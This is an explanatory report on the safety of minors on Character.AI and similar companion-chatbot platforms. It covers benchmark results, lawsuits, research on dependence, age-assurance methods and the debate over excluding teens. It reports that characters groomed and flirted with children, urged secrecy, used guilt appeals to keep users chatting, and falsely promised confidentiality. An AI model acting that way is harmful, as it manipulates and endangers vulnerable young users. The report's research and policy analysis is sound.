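Villains and criminals had unsafe-answer rates more than 15 points above their platform's average, and cruel or corrupt characters were about 13 points above it. Humble and optimistic characters were about 10 points below average, but on a typical platform they would still give unsafe answers to more than half of the questions. Characters written as children were also about 10 points below average, while teenage characters had about the same rate as adult ones. The choice of platform or model therefore seems to matter more than any single trait.

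Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of them, including Character.AI. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make popular characters less appealing, which would give companies a reason not to impose them. Their data cannot confirm this, because users may simply like villains, who are more willing to answer harmful questions.

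### Counting harmful characters

Some characters are a problem before anyone starts a chat. For Graphika's *Character Flaws*, López G., Siegel and McAweeney (2025) searched five large services for characters that sexualised minors, encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, or promoted hatred and violent extremism. The search by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, covered characters active at the end of January 2025.

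Graphika found more than 10,000 characters that presented minors sexually. Nearly all were on a single site for sharing character files, and the other four services, which included Character.AI, had a little over 100 in total. No service had more than 50 hateful or extremist characters. Graphika gives no total for characters that encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, but reports that the communities sharing them mostly discussed Character.AI.

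These numbers come from searches for particular terms, so they miss characters whose creators used other words. They also don't measure how many minors were exposed. The sexualised characters are mainly evidence about the people who make and use them, many of whom may be adults. The characters that encourage self-harm or disordered eating could matter more for young users, because people talk to them about their own condition. Graphika suggests that such characters meet a social need, since members of these communities often say they join to feel less alone. Even a small number of characters could have many users, because one popular character can have hundreds of millions of interactions.

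### The Garcia case and other family lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. The lawsuit concerned months of intimate conversations between her son and several characters, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Dupré reports that it alleged that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused his breakdown and death.

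Those claims remain allegations. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. Anyone in the United States who is in crisis, or worried about someone else, can call or text 988 at any time.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the lawsuit. Conway was not prepared to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, and she let Garcia argue that the app was a defectively designed product. Her order was important for later cases against chatbot companies, but it did not establish what caused Setzer's death, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

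No jury considered that question. A court filing of 7 January 2026 recorded a settlement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. The terms were not available at the time. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreements as "in principle". JURIST reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The company and the families' lawyers later promised to work together on young people's safety.

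Other families describe harm short of death. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother suing Character.AI said her son had needed psychiatric hospital care and was living in a residential treatment centre. She said he needed constant monitoring to keep him alive and that his siblings had been traumatised. Her account, which blames the platform, is also an allegation.

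Chat logs from a case like this can show details that no survey would pick up, such as what a character said at a particular moment, how the user replied and how the relationship changed over several months. They can't show what would have happened without the chats. A character might deepen a teenager's distress, or the teenager might turn to the character because the distress was already deepening, or both. Among millions of young users, some would be in crisis at any given time even if the platform had no effect on anyone's health, so the number of lawsuits doesn't measure risk. That doesn't excuse a character's bad responses to a user who is visibly in trouble.

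### Teenagers who say they can't stop

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined posts by teenagers who worried about their own use of Character.AI. One said they could not stay off the site for more than an hour, and another wrote that an obsession with a character was "taking over my life". Others said they had dropped their hobbies. One recalled that they used to get straight As and feel confident.

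Many of them were also embarrassed. They dreaded telling future friends what they had talked about and asked strangers how to cut down. The study treats this as the conflict stage of an addiction, in which someone sees the damage a habit is doing but continues.

A larger follow-up, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and sorted them into 53 topics. Users described emotional dependence, replacing people with chatbots, and trouble at school and in their social lives. They felt guilt, obligation and grief over characters they knew to be artificial, which suggests that a label reading "this is not a real person" may not prevent attachment.

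Neither study can show how common such problems are. Contented users rarely post about how to quit. A single post can also supply several quotations, and in this case the average was more than four. Kieserman and colleagues found 830 posts about addiction to these platforms, but they had searched for the word and included a forum devoted to the subject. In Robb and Mann's survey, which also reached contented users, only 6 percent of teenage companion users spent more time with companions than with friends, though the group is so large that this is still a lot of teenagers.

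The companies may make it harder to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' farewells with tactics such as guilt appeals and hints that they would miss something. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample. ParentsTogether Action received many similar notifications, which a teenager trying to cut down would have had to ignore. For example, a character who had been planning to run away with a 14-year-old sent him messages about how impatient she was getting.

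### Do the chats make people feel worse?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions*, and 244 of them also donated chats. People with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to characters for companionship. Those who did so tended to report lower well-being, especially if they chatted intensively and revealed a lot about themselves. The survey was not of minors, and it measured users at only one point in time, so it can't show whether loneliness led people to the characters or the characters made people lonelier.

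Following the same people over time can help separate these explanations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. The finding fits what psychologists call social displacement, in which time spent on one relationship leaves less time for another.

This is stronger evidence than the snapshot, but it isn't decisive. Depression or a move to a new town could lead someone to use a chatbot more and have less contact with friends, which would produce the same pattern in the survey. None of the study's three research questions concerns age, so it doesn't answer them separately for teenagers.

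An experiment can avoid the problem that chatbot users are self-selected. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to 21 days of either daily chats with an AI companion or word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. That counts against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for everyone. But three weeks with an assigned chatbot is very different from two years with a favourite anime character, and an average over 183 people could easily hide serious dependence in a few.

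Results from adults may not apply to teenagers. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of the research, makes this point about studies linking loneliness and depression to companionship with chatbots. It suggests that adolescents may be more vulnerable to very humanlike systems because they are still developing. On the other hand, teenagers may be less vulnerable than some adults because they have more contact with other people. A fifteen-year-old has to see others at school five days a week, whereas a lonely adult who works from home may have nobody else to talk to.

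*I am here for you* (2025) reports that conversational AI with a relational, friend-like style appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. If so, young people who use companions heavily would probably be unhappier than their classmates even if the chats did them no harm. Any harm would also tend to fall on the teenagers least able to cope with it. No published trial or long-term study seems to have measured how character platforms affect minors' well-being yet.

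### Comfort, practice and support

The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed also describe benefits. Users found comfort in their chats and felt that somebody recognised what they were going through, and some explored their identity or rehearsed relationships. Users can do these things with a character at any hour, without worrying what classmates will say.

Other research also points to benefits, although little of it concerns user-made characters. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* describes surveys in which a sizeable minority of adolescents and young adults said they had asked generative AI for mental health advice and found it useful. The review also cites tests in which consumer chatbots, especially companion-style products, responded inconsistently to messages about adolescent health crises, so a teenager who usually finds a chatbot helpful could still get a bad answer during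 a crisis.

Support from a chatbot may matter a great deal to a few people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* discusses research on loneliness and suicide prevention among college students who used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early language model. The paper concludes that companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress and should be studied carefully rather than dismissed. Most college students are adults, but their experience makes it harder to argue that every emotional conversation with a chatbot is dangerous.

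Teenagers' reports of addiction and comfort both come from people who chose to post, and neither has a comparison group, so it would be inconsistent to believe the first and dismiss the second. A user who felt better after a chat might have felt just as good after phoning a friend or writing in a diary, or might have had no one to phone. Comfort and dependence can also come from the same features. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that the features that make companions engaging, including constant availability and memory of past conversations, can support sensitive disclosures but also change what teenagers expect from intimacy.

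Surveys that measure only whether users found a character helpful will miss some of its effects. Emma's therapist character might have received a good rating for encouraging her to visit the man she had met online. A better study would also record whether users later slept well, went to school and talked to the people around them.

### Does the fandom or the trope change the risk?

No study has yet shown that a fandom itself makes a conversation more or less risky. Wei and colleagues did not label fandoms, and ParentsTogether Action chose different characters for different children, so the character, the child and the subject changed together. Garcia's case involved a *Game of Thrones* character, but one case cannot show whether an original queen character would have spoken differently.

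A character's fandom might affect these conversations. A model can draw on what it has learned about a famous work, including the violent parts. Zoro, a swordsman in *One Piece*, told Emma that he would use a weapon if necessary to stop anyone from taking her away. Fans may also already be attached to a character after years with the series.

Imitations of real people raise a more specific concern, because a teenager might believe that the real Patrick Mahomes is typing, whereas no teenager would believe that of Eeyore. Some of the celebrity characters that ParentsTogether Action tested had voices very close to the originals, which would have made them more convincing. However, a character posing as an unfamiliar human therapist may be more believable than one posing as a famous footballer, who is unlikely to have time to chat with strangers. Singers and actors were also among the safest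 groups in Wei and colleagues' results.

The evidence on tropes is better, but it is correlational. Characters from the criminal world were less safe, which suggests that mafia romances may be riskier than most. Classmates and school students were also among the less safe groups, even though Lee and Joseph describe the typical school-crush scene as innocent. Villains tend to be cruel, and on some platforms they may be more likely to be allowed to produce adult content. Wei and colleagues tested each trait separately, so it is unclear which traits made characters less safe.

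We also can't learn much about how a character treats a child from its willingness to answer harmful questions. Teachers were among the ten safest occupations in the benchmark, but the art teacher character who confessed his feelings to a 12-year-old would also have scored well if he had refused to answer harmful questions, such as ones about credit card fraud.

A fairly simple experiment, similar to the one Kieserman and colleagues ran with copies of one character, could test the replies directly. A researcher could copy a cold husband character, make him a sorcerer from *Jujutsu Kaisen* in half the copies and a man with no fandom in the rest, and send them all the same messages. Another set of copies could keep the character's name but make him a friend instead of a husband. Any consistent difference in the replies would be due to the fandom in the first set and the trope in the second.

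The effect on users would be much harder to test, because few ethics committees would let researchers assign fifteen-year-olds to chat with a possessive boyfriend character for a month. The company's records of minors' chats could provide some of the missing evidence, if researchers could study them with proper privacy safeguards.

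## Why is it hard to know how old a user is?

A platform can give minors extra protection only if it can tell which users are minors. Methods for doing this, known as age assurance, include asking for a birth date, estimating age from a face or behaviour, checking an identity document, and relying on a signal from the user's phone. The methods that require little from users tend to miss many minors, while the stricter ones require adults to show a document or their face. Age is also harder to judge from what people type on character platforms, because much of it is fiction, sometimes including the age they give.

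### Typing in a birth date

In self-declaration, the user enters a date of birth and the service accepts it without checking. This takes seconds, which suits companies that want someone who follows a link to be chatting within a minute. The method works as well in a browser as in an app, and because it needs no document, it wrongly shuts out very few adults.

Errors in declared ages are hard to measure, because a company that has only declared ages has nothing to compare them with. Most of the errors are probably minors claiming to be adults, since few adults gain anything by claiming to be 15. A declared age of 15 is therefore fairly good evidence that the user is a minor, but a declared age of 25 is weak evidence that the user is an adult.

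The state attorneys general made a similar complaint in their October 2026 bankruptcy notice. They said, Bot Mutiny reports, that minors had used Character.AI widely "without adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025". They want any buyer to use more than declared birth dates.

### Judging age from a face

In facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie, a model trained on photos of people of known age estimates the user's age, and the service compares that estimate with its age limit. Researchers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between estimated and real age in either direction. If a system judges one 15-year-old to be 17 and another to be 14, its mean absolute error is 1.5 years.

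The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test, open to any developer, of algorithms that estimate age from faces. In 2014, the best algorithm had a mean error of 4.3 years. By October 2024, an algorithm from the British company Yoti had a mean error of 1.88 years for children aged 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. But an error of nearly two years is still large when the age band is only four years wide. Yoti's algorithm placed only 57 percent of those children in the 13-to-16 band, and it also put 8 percent of 8- to 12-year-olds there.

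The rankings have changed since then. NIST's January 2026 results included new algorithms from Yoti and the Swiss firm Privately, as Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports. The American vendor ROC (2026) then announced that it had the lowest mean error in NIST's child online safety test.

The accuracy of age estimation from photos depends heavily on the vendor. One of NIST's tests imitates shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. In the first round, each algorithm would have let through between 5 and 35 percent of the underage people in one set of photos, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. NIST uses application, border and police photos, which may be easier or harder to judge than a selfie taken in a dark room.

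Australia's government paid for a test closer to ordinary use, in which school pupils and mystery shoppers tried commercial systems. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025) reports a mean error of 1.3 to 1.5 years for the best systems. The table shows how often the systems classified people of each age as old enough, averaged over seven providers for an age limit of 13 and six for a limit of 16.

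| Real age | Judged to be 13 or over | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 47% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |
| 18 | Almost 100% | 98% |

In the trial, most 12-year-olds passed as 13, and nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed as 16. The results for the age limit of 16 would have been worse if they had included two providers that did consistently badly. According to the trial's commentary, systems reliably reject 11- and 12-year-olds when the limit is 13, but the table contradicts this.

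Character.AI needs to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, so the limit of 18 matters more to it than either of those two. The trial's remedy is a buffer around the limit, so a service for adults might accept anyone who appears to be at least 21, refuse anyone who appears to be under 15, and ask everybody in between for other evidence. According to the trial, wrong admissions of people under 18 fall close to zero once the estimated age reaches 21 or 22.

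An age buffer works well for a whisky shop with middle-aged customers. But a large share of the adults on a character platform are probably in their late teens and early twenties, so many would fall inside the buffer and have to prove their age some other way.

The trial also found that the systems were less accurate for older adults, people who are not white, and women and girls near the age limits. Developers had few photos of Indigenous Australians to train the systems on. Underage users with darker skin were more likely to be wrongly judged old enough.

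### What a voice adds

Character.AI also offers voice calls, and a voice contains clues to age that typed words lack. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of American children aged 5 to 11 to three language models that can process sound. Depending on the model and the recording, between 2.5 and 42.5 percent of the answers put the child over 13. Programs built to judge age from speech do better.

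A model that is wrong in only a small share of its answers can still misjudge many children at least once if it is asked about each child repeatedly. One of Google's models was wrong in 6 percent of its answers about recordings with background noise. But the researchers questioned it 27 times about each child, and for two-thirds of the children, at least one answer put their age over 13. A platform that checks the same people repeatedly therefore needs to know how its errors add up across checks.

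Two of the failures were unrelated to children's voices. A fault in a software library scrambled the recordings before they reached Google's model, which gave no warning and estimated an average age of 37 for children whose average age was 7. Then OpenAI replaced the model the researchers were testing, and the new one refused every question about whether a child was over 13 or over 18.

When an age check gives no answer, the platform still has to decide how to treat the user. In one test, 15 percent of the children would have passed as over 13 if no answer counted as "child", and 80 percent if it counted as "adult". A vendor's advertised error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor explains how it counted these cases. Stewart and colleagues note that none of the current age assurance regulations they reviewed specifies an acceptable error rate.

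### Documents and phones

Document checks establish a user's age without estimating it. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the birth date and checks that the document looks genuine. Many services also compare its photo with a selfie. A real document gives the exact birth date, so a mean error in years would be a poor measure of accuracy. The check can still be wrong about whether the document is genuine or belongs to the person presenting it.

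Document checks mainly burden adults who have no suitable document, such as an 18-year-old who neither drives nor travels abroad. Others have a passport but don't want to send it to a company that also knows what they say to a companion chatbot. The Age Assurance Technology Trial therefore also examined age inference, which uses existing records instead of a document or a face. The trial's *Part E* considers how well this method serves people with few documents and people with little digital history, who may have no records to search.

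With a phone or app-store signal, a parent enters a child's age once, and the device then sends the child's age band to apps. Apple already lets families share an age range this way. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who writes for an American technology policy think tank, opposes age checks for all users and argues for a similar "child flag" that parents could switch on when setting up a device.

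An optional flag that parents set on a child's phone would need hardly any data and would spare most adults an age check. It would wrongly identify an adult as a child only in unusual cases, such as when a second-hand phone still has a child's settings. But a phone without the flag could belong to an adult or to a child whose parents never set it. There seems to be no published estimate of how often parents would leave it unset.

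Character platforms also run in web browsers, so a signal that only apps can read would not cover people who use the website. Ambrose's proposal would have the device send the signal to websites too.

### Judging age from behaviour

Behavioural age estimation uses what a service already knows about an account to estimate the user's age. The company chooses some signals, trains a model on accounts whose ages it trusts, and uses the model to score how likely every other user is to be a minor. It then treats accounts that score above a set cut-off as belonging to minors. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI lists some of the signals that ChatGPT uses: the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, usage over time and the user's stated age. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people talk about.

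Some of these signals are probably less useful on a character platform. Asking ChatGPT for help with quadratic equations is a fairly strong hint that a user is a teenager. Chatting with Bakugo, the *My Hero Academia* hero, or acting out a school story is a much weaker hint, because adults enjoy both.

A model that guesses users' ages from the stories they role-play and the hours they are online could easily be wrong. It might take a 34-year-old teacher for a minor because he spends his evenings and school holidays role-playing in a superhero academy, or take a 15-year-old for an adult because the teenager role-plays as the head of a crime family late at night.

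### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 20 million users, 2 million of them minors, and its model catches 90 percent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 1,800,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Adults | 900,000 | 17,100,000 | 18,000,000 |
| All users | 2,700,000 | 17,300,000 | 20,000,000 |

The model misses 200,000 minors. It also wrongly flags 900,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone flagged. Their share is this high, even though the model flags only 5 percent of adults, because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

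The company could lower the cut-off to catch more minors. If the model then caught 95 percent of minors but flagged 15 percent of adults, it would miss only 100,000 minors. But it would also flag 2.7 million adults, more than the number of minors it flagged. Compared with the higher cut-off, the platform would find another 100,000 minors and inconvenience another 1.8 million adults.

The result also depends on how many users are minors. If 6 million of the 20 million users were under 18, the original model would miss 600,000 of them, and adults would make up only 11 percent of the users it flagged. Nobody outside Character.AI knows the true share of minors, so the same error rates could mean mostly wrongly flagged adults or mostly missed minors.

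A second check helps wrongly flagged adults, but it can also admit minors whom the model correctly flagged. Suppose flagged users can appeal with a selfie, one in five of the wrongly flagged adults gives up, and 5 percent of the flagged minors pass. The platform would lose 180,000 wrongly flagged adults and admit another 90,000 minors, bringing the total number of minors admitted to 290,000.

### Can a conversation reveal someone's age?

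A long conversation ought to contain clues to a user's age, because people mention exams, bosses, curfews and mortgages. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of this. The team, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, compiled 8,328 Chinese conversations about either personal troubles or study. They tested their system on 1,665 of these, half by minors and half by adults, in which nobody stated an age or school year.

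The adult conversations were deliberately difficult. Some involved university students and people preparing for professional exams, who use many of the same words as schoolchildren. The system, built around one of Google's smaller models, had to quote the passage that supported its answer. It also had to ignore speakers' memories of their own schooldays and clues about other people, such as a parent's remarks about a child.

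In a test where half the speakers were under 18, it caught 90 percent of the minors, and 94 percent of those it flagged were minors. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the adults, which makes it slightly worse than the model in the worked example. On that example's platform, with one minor for every nine adults, only about 62 percent of the people it flagged would be minors.

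When the researchers asked the same Google model for a judgement without the extra instructions, it caught nearly as many minors but, by the same calculation, flagged about 18 percent of the adults.

Human readers also found the task hard. Fifty adults read 40 of the conversations, which the researchers had chosen to include many difficult ones, and were right 73 percent of the time. On the five borderline cases, they were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Human moderators are therefore unlikely to settle every doubtful case a company sends them.

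But the conversations were synthetic. Language models wrote them from requests for help and from school and adult curricula, so they contained clues to the speaker's stage of life. Real people may chat for an hour without giving any such clues. When Stewart and colleagues gave models written transcripts of children's speech, two of the models judged more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13. Many chat messages are no longer than 6 seconds of speech, and when the researchers cut the transcripts from about 30 seconds to 6, the average age estimate from Google's model rose from 11 to 16.

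Neither test included role-play, where even a plain statement of age may be untrue. Suppose a user tells Bodil, the invented lighthouse keeper, "I'm sixteen and I've never been to sea." The user could be a sixteen-year-old, or a retired sailor playing the new assistant. Likewise, a fifteen-year-old playing the harbour inspector might mention a wife and thirty years of service.

Some clues about a user's age come from text written by the character's creator or the model. If a creator's greeting begins with the user arriving late for class, the user is cast as a pupil before typing anything, and the model's replies may go on to mention homework and detention. A detector would have to exclude this text and then determine whether a user's reply such as "sorry, miss, I missed the bus" reflects the user's own life or the role they are playing.

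Automated systems already have trouble with role-play. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that Anthropic's classifiers often mislabelled *Dungeons & Dragons* role-play as harmful content. It also describes how the 14-year-old in the Garcia case used a persona to talk as a fantasy character, in chats that also turned to deeply personal matters. An age detector that discounted everything said in character might have ignored what he said about himself.

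The most useful clues to age are probably the moments when users step out of the story, for example to tell the character they have to stop because a parent is calling them to dinner. A model could look for these moments across many chats. This would plausibly work much better than judging any single scene, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on a character platform.

### Character.AI's own system

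Character.AI introduced its age checks in late 2025, when it announced the end of open-ended chat for minors. It built its own model to estimate a user's age, partly from the types of character they choose, as Welle reports in *Character.AI Implements Age Restrictions, Banning Users Under 18 from AI Character Chats*. The company combines this with other information from the site and from third parties. According to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a news report reposted by aggregoctt, it also planned to use conversations and linked social media accounts.

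The checks come in stages, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025):

1. The model examines the account. If it concludes that the user is an adult, the user does not have to do anything.
2. If it flags the account as a minor's and the user disagrees, the user can take a selfie.
3. If the selfie check fails, an outside company called Persona asks for an identity document.

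With this order, most adults don't have to submit a selfie or a document, but a minor whom the model classifies as an adult in the first stage also skips the other two.

The checks began in the United States and reached users there gradually. In November 2025, users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported that the app was working as before, and some American adults had not seen a check either. Early complaints, or a lack of them, are therefore a poor guide to how well the system works.

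Character.AI does not appear to have published an error rate for its age model, and may not know the rate very well itself. Adults wrongly flagged as minors have good reason to appeal, and successful appeals tell the company about those mistakes, but minors whom the model misses have no reason to report it. Unless the company checks a random sample of users by an independent method, it will learn far more about the adults it wrongly flags than about the minors it misses.

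In their notice, the attorneys general object that the limits on minors apply only to those the company correctly identifies, and that users can circumvent them. They also point out that the company adopted its restriction voluntarily, so a new owner could drop it. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found none of their nine conditions in the 48-page contract offered to bidders. Character.AI's chief executive nevertheless says that the new owner is committed to its safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

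### How other companies approach it

OpenAI also begins with a behavioural model and sends users who appeal its age estimate to Persona. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers, including limits on romantic and violent role-play. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate, though the company says it is still learning which signals improve accuracy. Stewart and colleagues note that Meta has also built age prediction into its products to decide which safeguards apply. Roblox relies more on facial age estimation, which helps sort players into age groups.

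Anthropic does not allow minors to use its chatbot, Claude. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and restores them if the user passes an age check by Yoti.

Mistaking an adult for a minor has different consequences under these policies. OpenAI gives the adult a more cautious ChatGPT until an appeal succeeds. On Character.AI the adult loses open-ended chat, which is most of what the site is for, and on Claude they lose the whole account. A company can reasonably flag people on weaker evidence when being flagged does them little harm. That favours OpenAI's approach for doubtful cases, provided the cautious version is safe for the teenagers who get it.

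### Privacy and access

Ambrose objects to age checks mainly because they force companies to collect more personal information in order to protect children. This is especially worrying on a character platform, where the company may already have records of a user's sexual fantasies or thoughts of suicide. Linking those records to a name and a passport photo would make a leak far more dangerous.

Estimating age from behaviour doesn't require users to show a passport, but it does require examining their activity and sometimes their conversations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that inferring age from indirect remarks creates privacy risks. They advise against basing serious automatic decisions on the result alone and want users to be able to appeal. According to its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI stops predicting the age of users who verify it through Persona, though verification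 is another form of scrutiny.

The usual reply to the privacy objection is that the platform doesn't need to see the evidence. According to PiunikaWeb, Character.AI says that it never receives users' identity documents and that Persona deletes them after a week. Persona passes OpenAI only a birth date or an estimated age. Discord goes further with selfies. Its *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says that any partner that estimates age from a selfie must now do so entirely on the user's device.

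These arrangements reduce the risk, but users have to trust every company in the chain to keep its word. Biometric Update reports that the Australian trial found some providers building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. According to the trial, such tools could lead companies to keep more data than they need.

Private data can also be put up for sale when a company goes bankrupt. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a therapist character that assured a tester that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". The company later offered users' private conversations for sale along with its other assets. If Character.AI has described its arrangements correctly, it holds no identity documents that it could sell with those conversations. That is a good argument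 for having separate organizations hold conversations and identity documents.

A more ambitious approach is to prove a user's age in a way that reveals only their age band. A bank or government office that already knows someone's birth date issues a digital credential confirming that they are over 18, with a signature that is very hard to forge. The user keeps the credential on their phone. When a platform requests proof of age, the phone presents this confirmation and the platform checks the signature, without learning the user's name or birthday. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes a reusable token from Yoti that applies the same idea, so users do not have to repeat the full check at every site.

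Such a proof would answer much of the privacy objection, if its designers also prevented sites from recognising the same credential and sharing information about its holder. It would do less to improve access, because someone still has to establish the person's age before issuing it. According to the Australian trial, age estimates, such as those made from a face, are too uncertain to support a lasting credential. An adult with no passport, driving licence or bank record would therefore still have to take a selfie at each site that asked, and might be refused for looking too young.

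## Should minors be kept out of open-ended chat?

Since 25 November 2025, Character.AI has barred users it identifies as under 18 from chatting freely with its characters. The company had good reason to do this, since it had already tried milder limits and its characters still groomed adults posing as children. The rule's benefit is harder to judge because it depends on how many minors the rule reached and what they used instead. The company adopted it voluntarily, and within a year was bankrupt and selling the platform to a buyer that could drop the rule.

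### What the company changed

Character.AI announced the change on 29 October 2025, giving teenagers 27 days' notice before it took effect on 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that they could at first still chat for two hours a day, and that this limit shrank until the chats ended. The rule also applied outside the United States. Australia's eSafety Commissioner gives the same starting date in its guide to the app.

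The main replacement was Stories, in which users pick characters and a premise, then choose between options to steer the plot. In an open-ended chat with Bodil, the invented lighthouse keeper, a fifteen-year-old could ignore the broken lamp and tell her about being bullied. In a story about Bodil, the same teenager might choose between fetching oil and climbing the tower. The Stories format gives users far fewer chances to confide in a character, and the model far fewer chances to respond badly. But Kentucky's allegations about Stories suggest that the format doesn't guarantee mild content.

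Minors could also still generate images, with safety limits, and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. A teenager attached to a character could therefore revisit past conversations but no longer talk to it.

The company said it was responding to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it mentioned questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A company can try to block sexual or cruel replies, but better filters would not prevent any harm a teenager might suffer from months of attachment to a character whose every message is innocuous.

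The company did not claim that anyone had shown this second kind of harm. It was also facing lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers, so concern for teenagers was probably not its only motive.

### The case for exclusion

The strongest evidence for keeping minors out is that milder measures had failed. Character.AI announced new limits for teenagers in December 2024, but in ParentsTogether Action's later test, those limits often failed when a character flirted with a child or encouraged secrecy.

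Better limits might have worked, but these conversations are unusually hard to control. Reviewing a character before publication does little to control what the model generates later. Filters that check one message at a time can also miss a gradual change in which few messages would look alarming alone. For example, an adult character might praise a child's drawing one day, ask her not to mention their chats the next, and tell her a week later that only he understands her.

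Supporters of exclusion also worry about dependence. Some teenagers wrote on Reddit that they wanted to stop using Character.AI and couldn't, so advice to use it in moderation would not have helped them much. A time limit might help, but it would have to be fairly strict. The company's temporary limit of two hours a day was well above the 75 minutes its average user spent on the platform, so it would have constrained only the heavier users. But the evidence is mixed, since word games were more habit-forming than companion chatbots in the 21-day trial.

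Another argument for keeping minors out is that a fifteen-year-old who is wrongly excluded can come back at 18, while a suicide is irreversible. Even a small chance that open-ended chat contributes to suicides might therefore justify a long wait. But the same reasoning would also keep teenagers from swimming and riding bicycles. The argument only works if the benefits of the chats are small or available elsewhere.

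Some young users might accept a strict rule. Most voters in the Discord server's poll on a minimum age chose 17, and many of them were probably minors voting to exclude themselves. But the poll was about unsupervised use, and many voters may have accepted younger teenagers chatting with a parent's knowledge.

### The case against exclusion

The restriction took away activities that some minors valued. Before it, young Discord members had used characters to invent plots, seek comfort and explore their identities. Stories can preserve some of the plotting, and teenagers can still write fiction without a chatbot. Comfort and rehearsal are harder to replace with a menu of options, because users need to be able to say things the designers did not foresee.

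The evidence for these benefits is no better than the evidence for dependence. The benefits may also be small and widespread while the harms are rare and severe. In that case, excluding teenagers would leave most of them slightly worse off and a few much better off, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is justified.

The rule also treats a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old the same. Most of the harms that ParentsTogether Action recorded would be bad for either, but the 17-year-old will get unrestricted access within a year and may have relied on the chats for years.

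A further objection is that the rule protects only the minors whom the company identifies, and gives minors more reason to lie about their age. Before November 2025, a fifteen-year-old who gave a real birth date lost access to some characters and content. Now they lose open-ended chat altogether. Those who lie successfully get the adult service, without the protections built for teenagers. Character.AI's age checks will catch some of them, but the minors most attached to a character have the strongest reason to evade the checks, so the rule may work least well for the users who most need it.

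Exclusion is still useful despite this objection, because a rule that keeps out casual users prevents some of them from becoming dependent. But the objection means a company can't treat everyone left on the platform as an adult and still needs to make the characters reasonably safe.

### Where would the teenagers go?

Excluded minors may move to another site, and most of Character.AI's rivals did worse than it in Wei and colleagues' safety tests. Rivals that officially admit only adults, such as Chai, have no obvious reason to build a gentler version for the teenagers who get in anyway.

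A rough calculation suggests that excluding minors from Character.AI would reduce the total risk to them unless about half or more moved to other platforms. The safest platform in those tests gave unsafe answers to just under 39 percent of the questions, and the least safe to 80 percent, so no rival's rate could be much more than twice Character.AI's. The calculation assumes that the risk to minors differs by the same factor and, as a worst case, that every minor who moves chooses the least safe platform.

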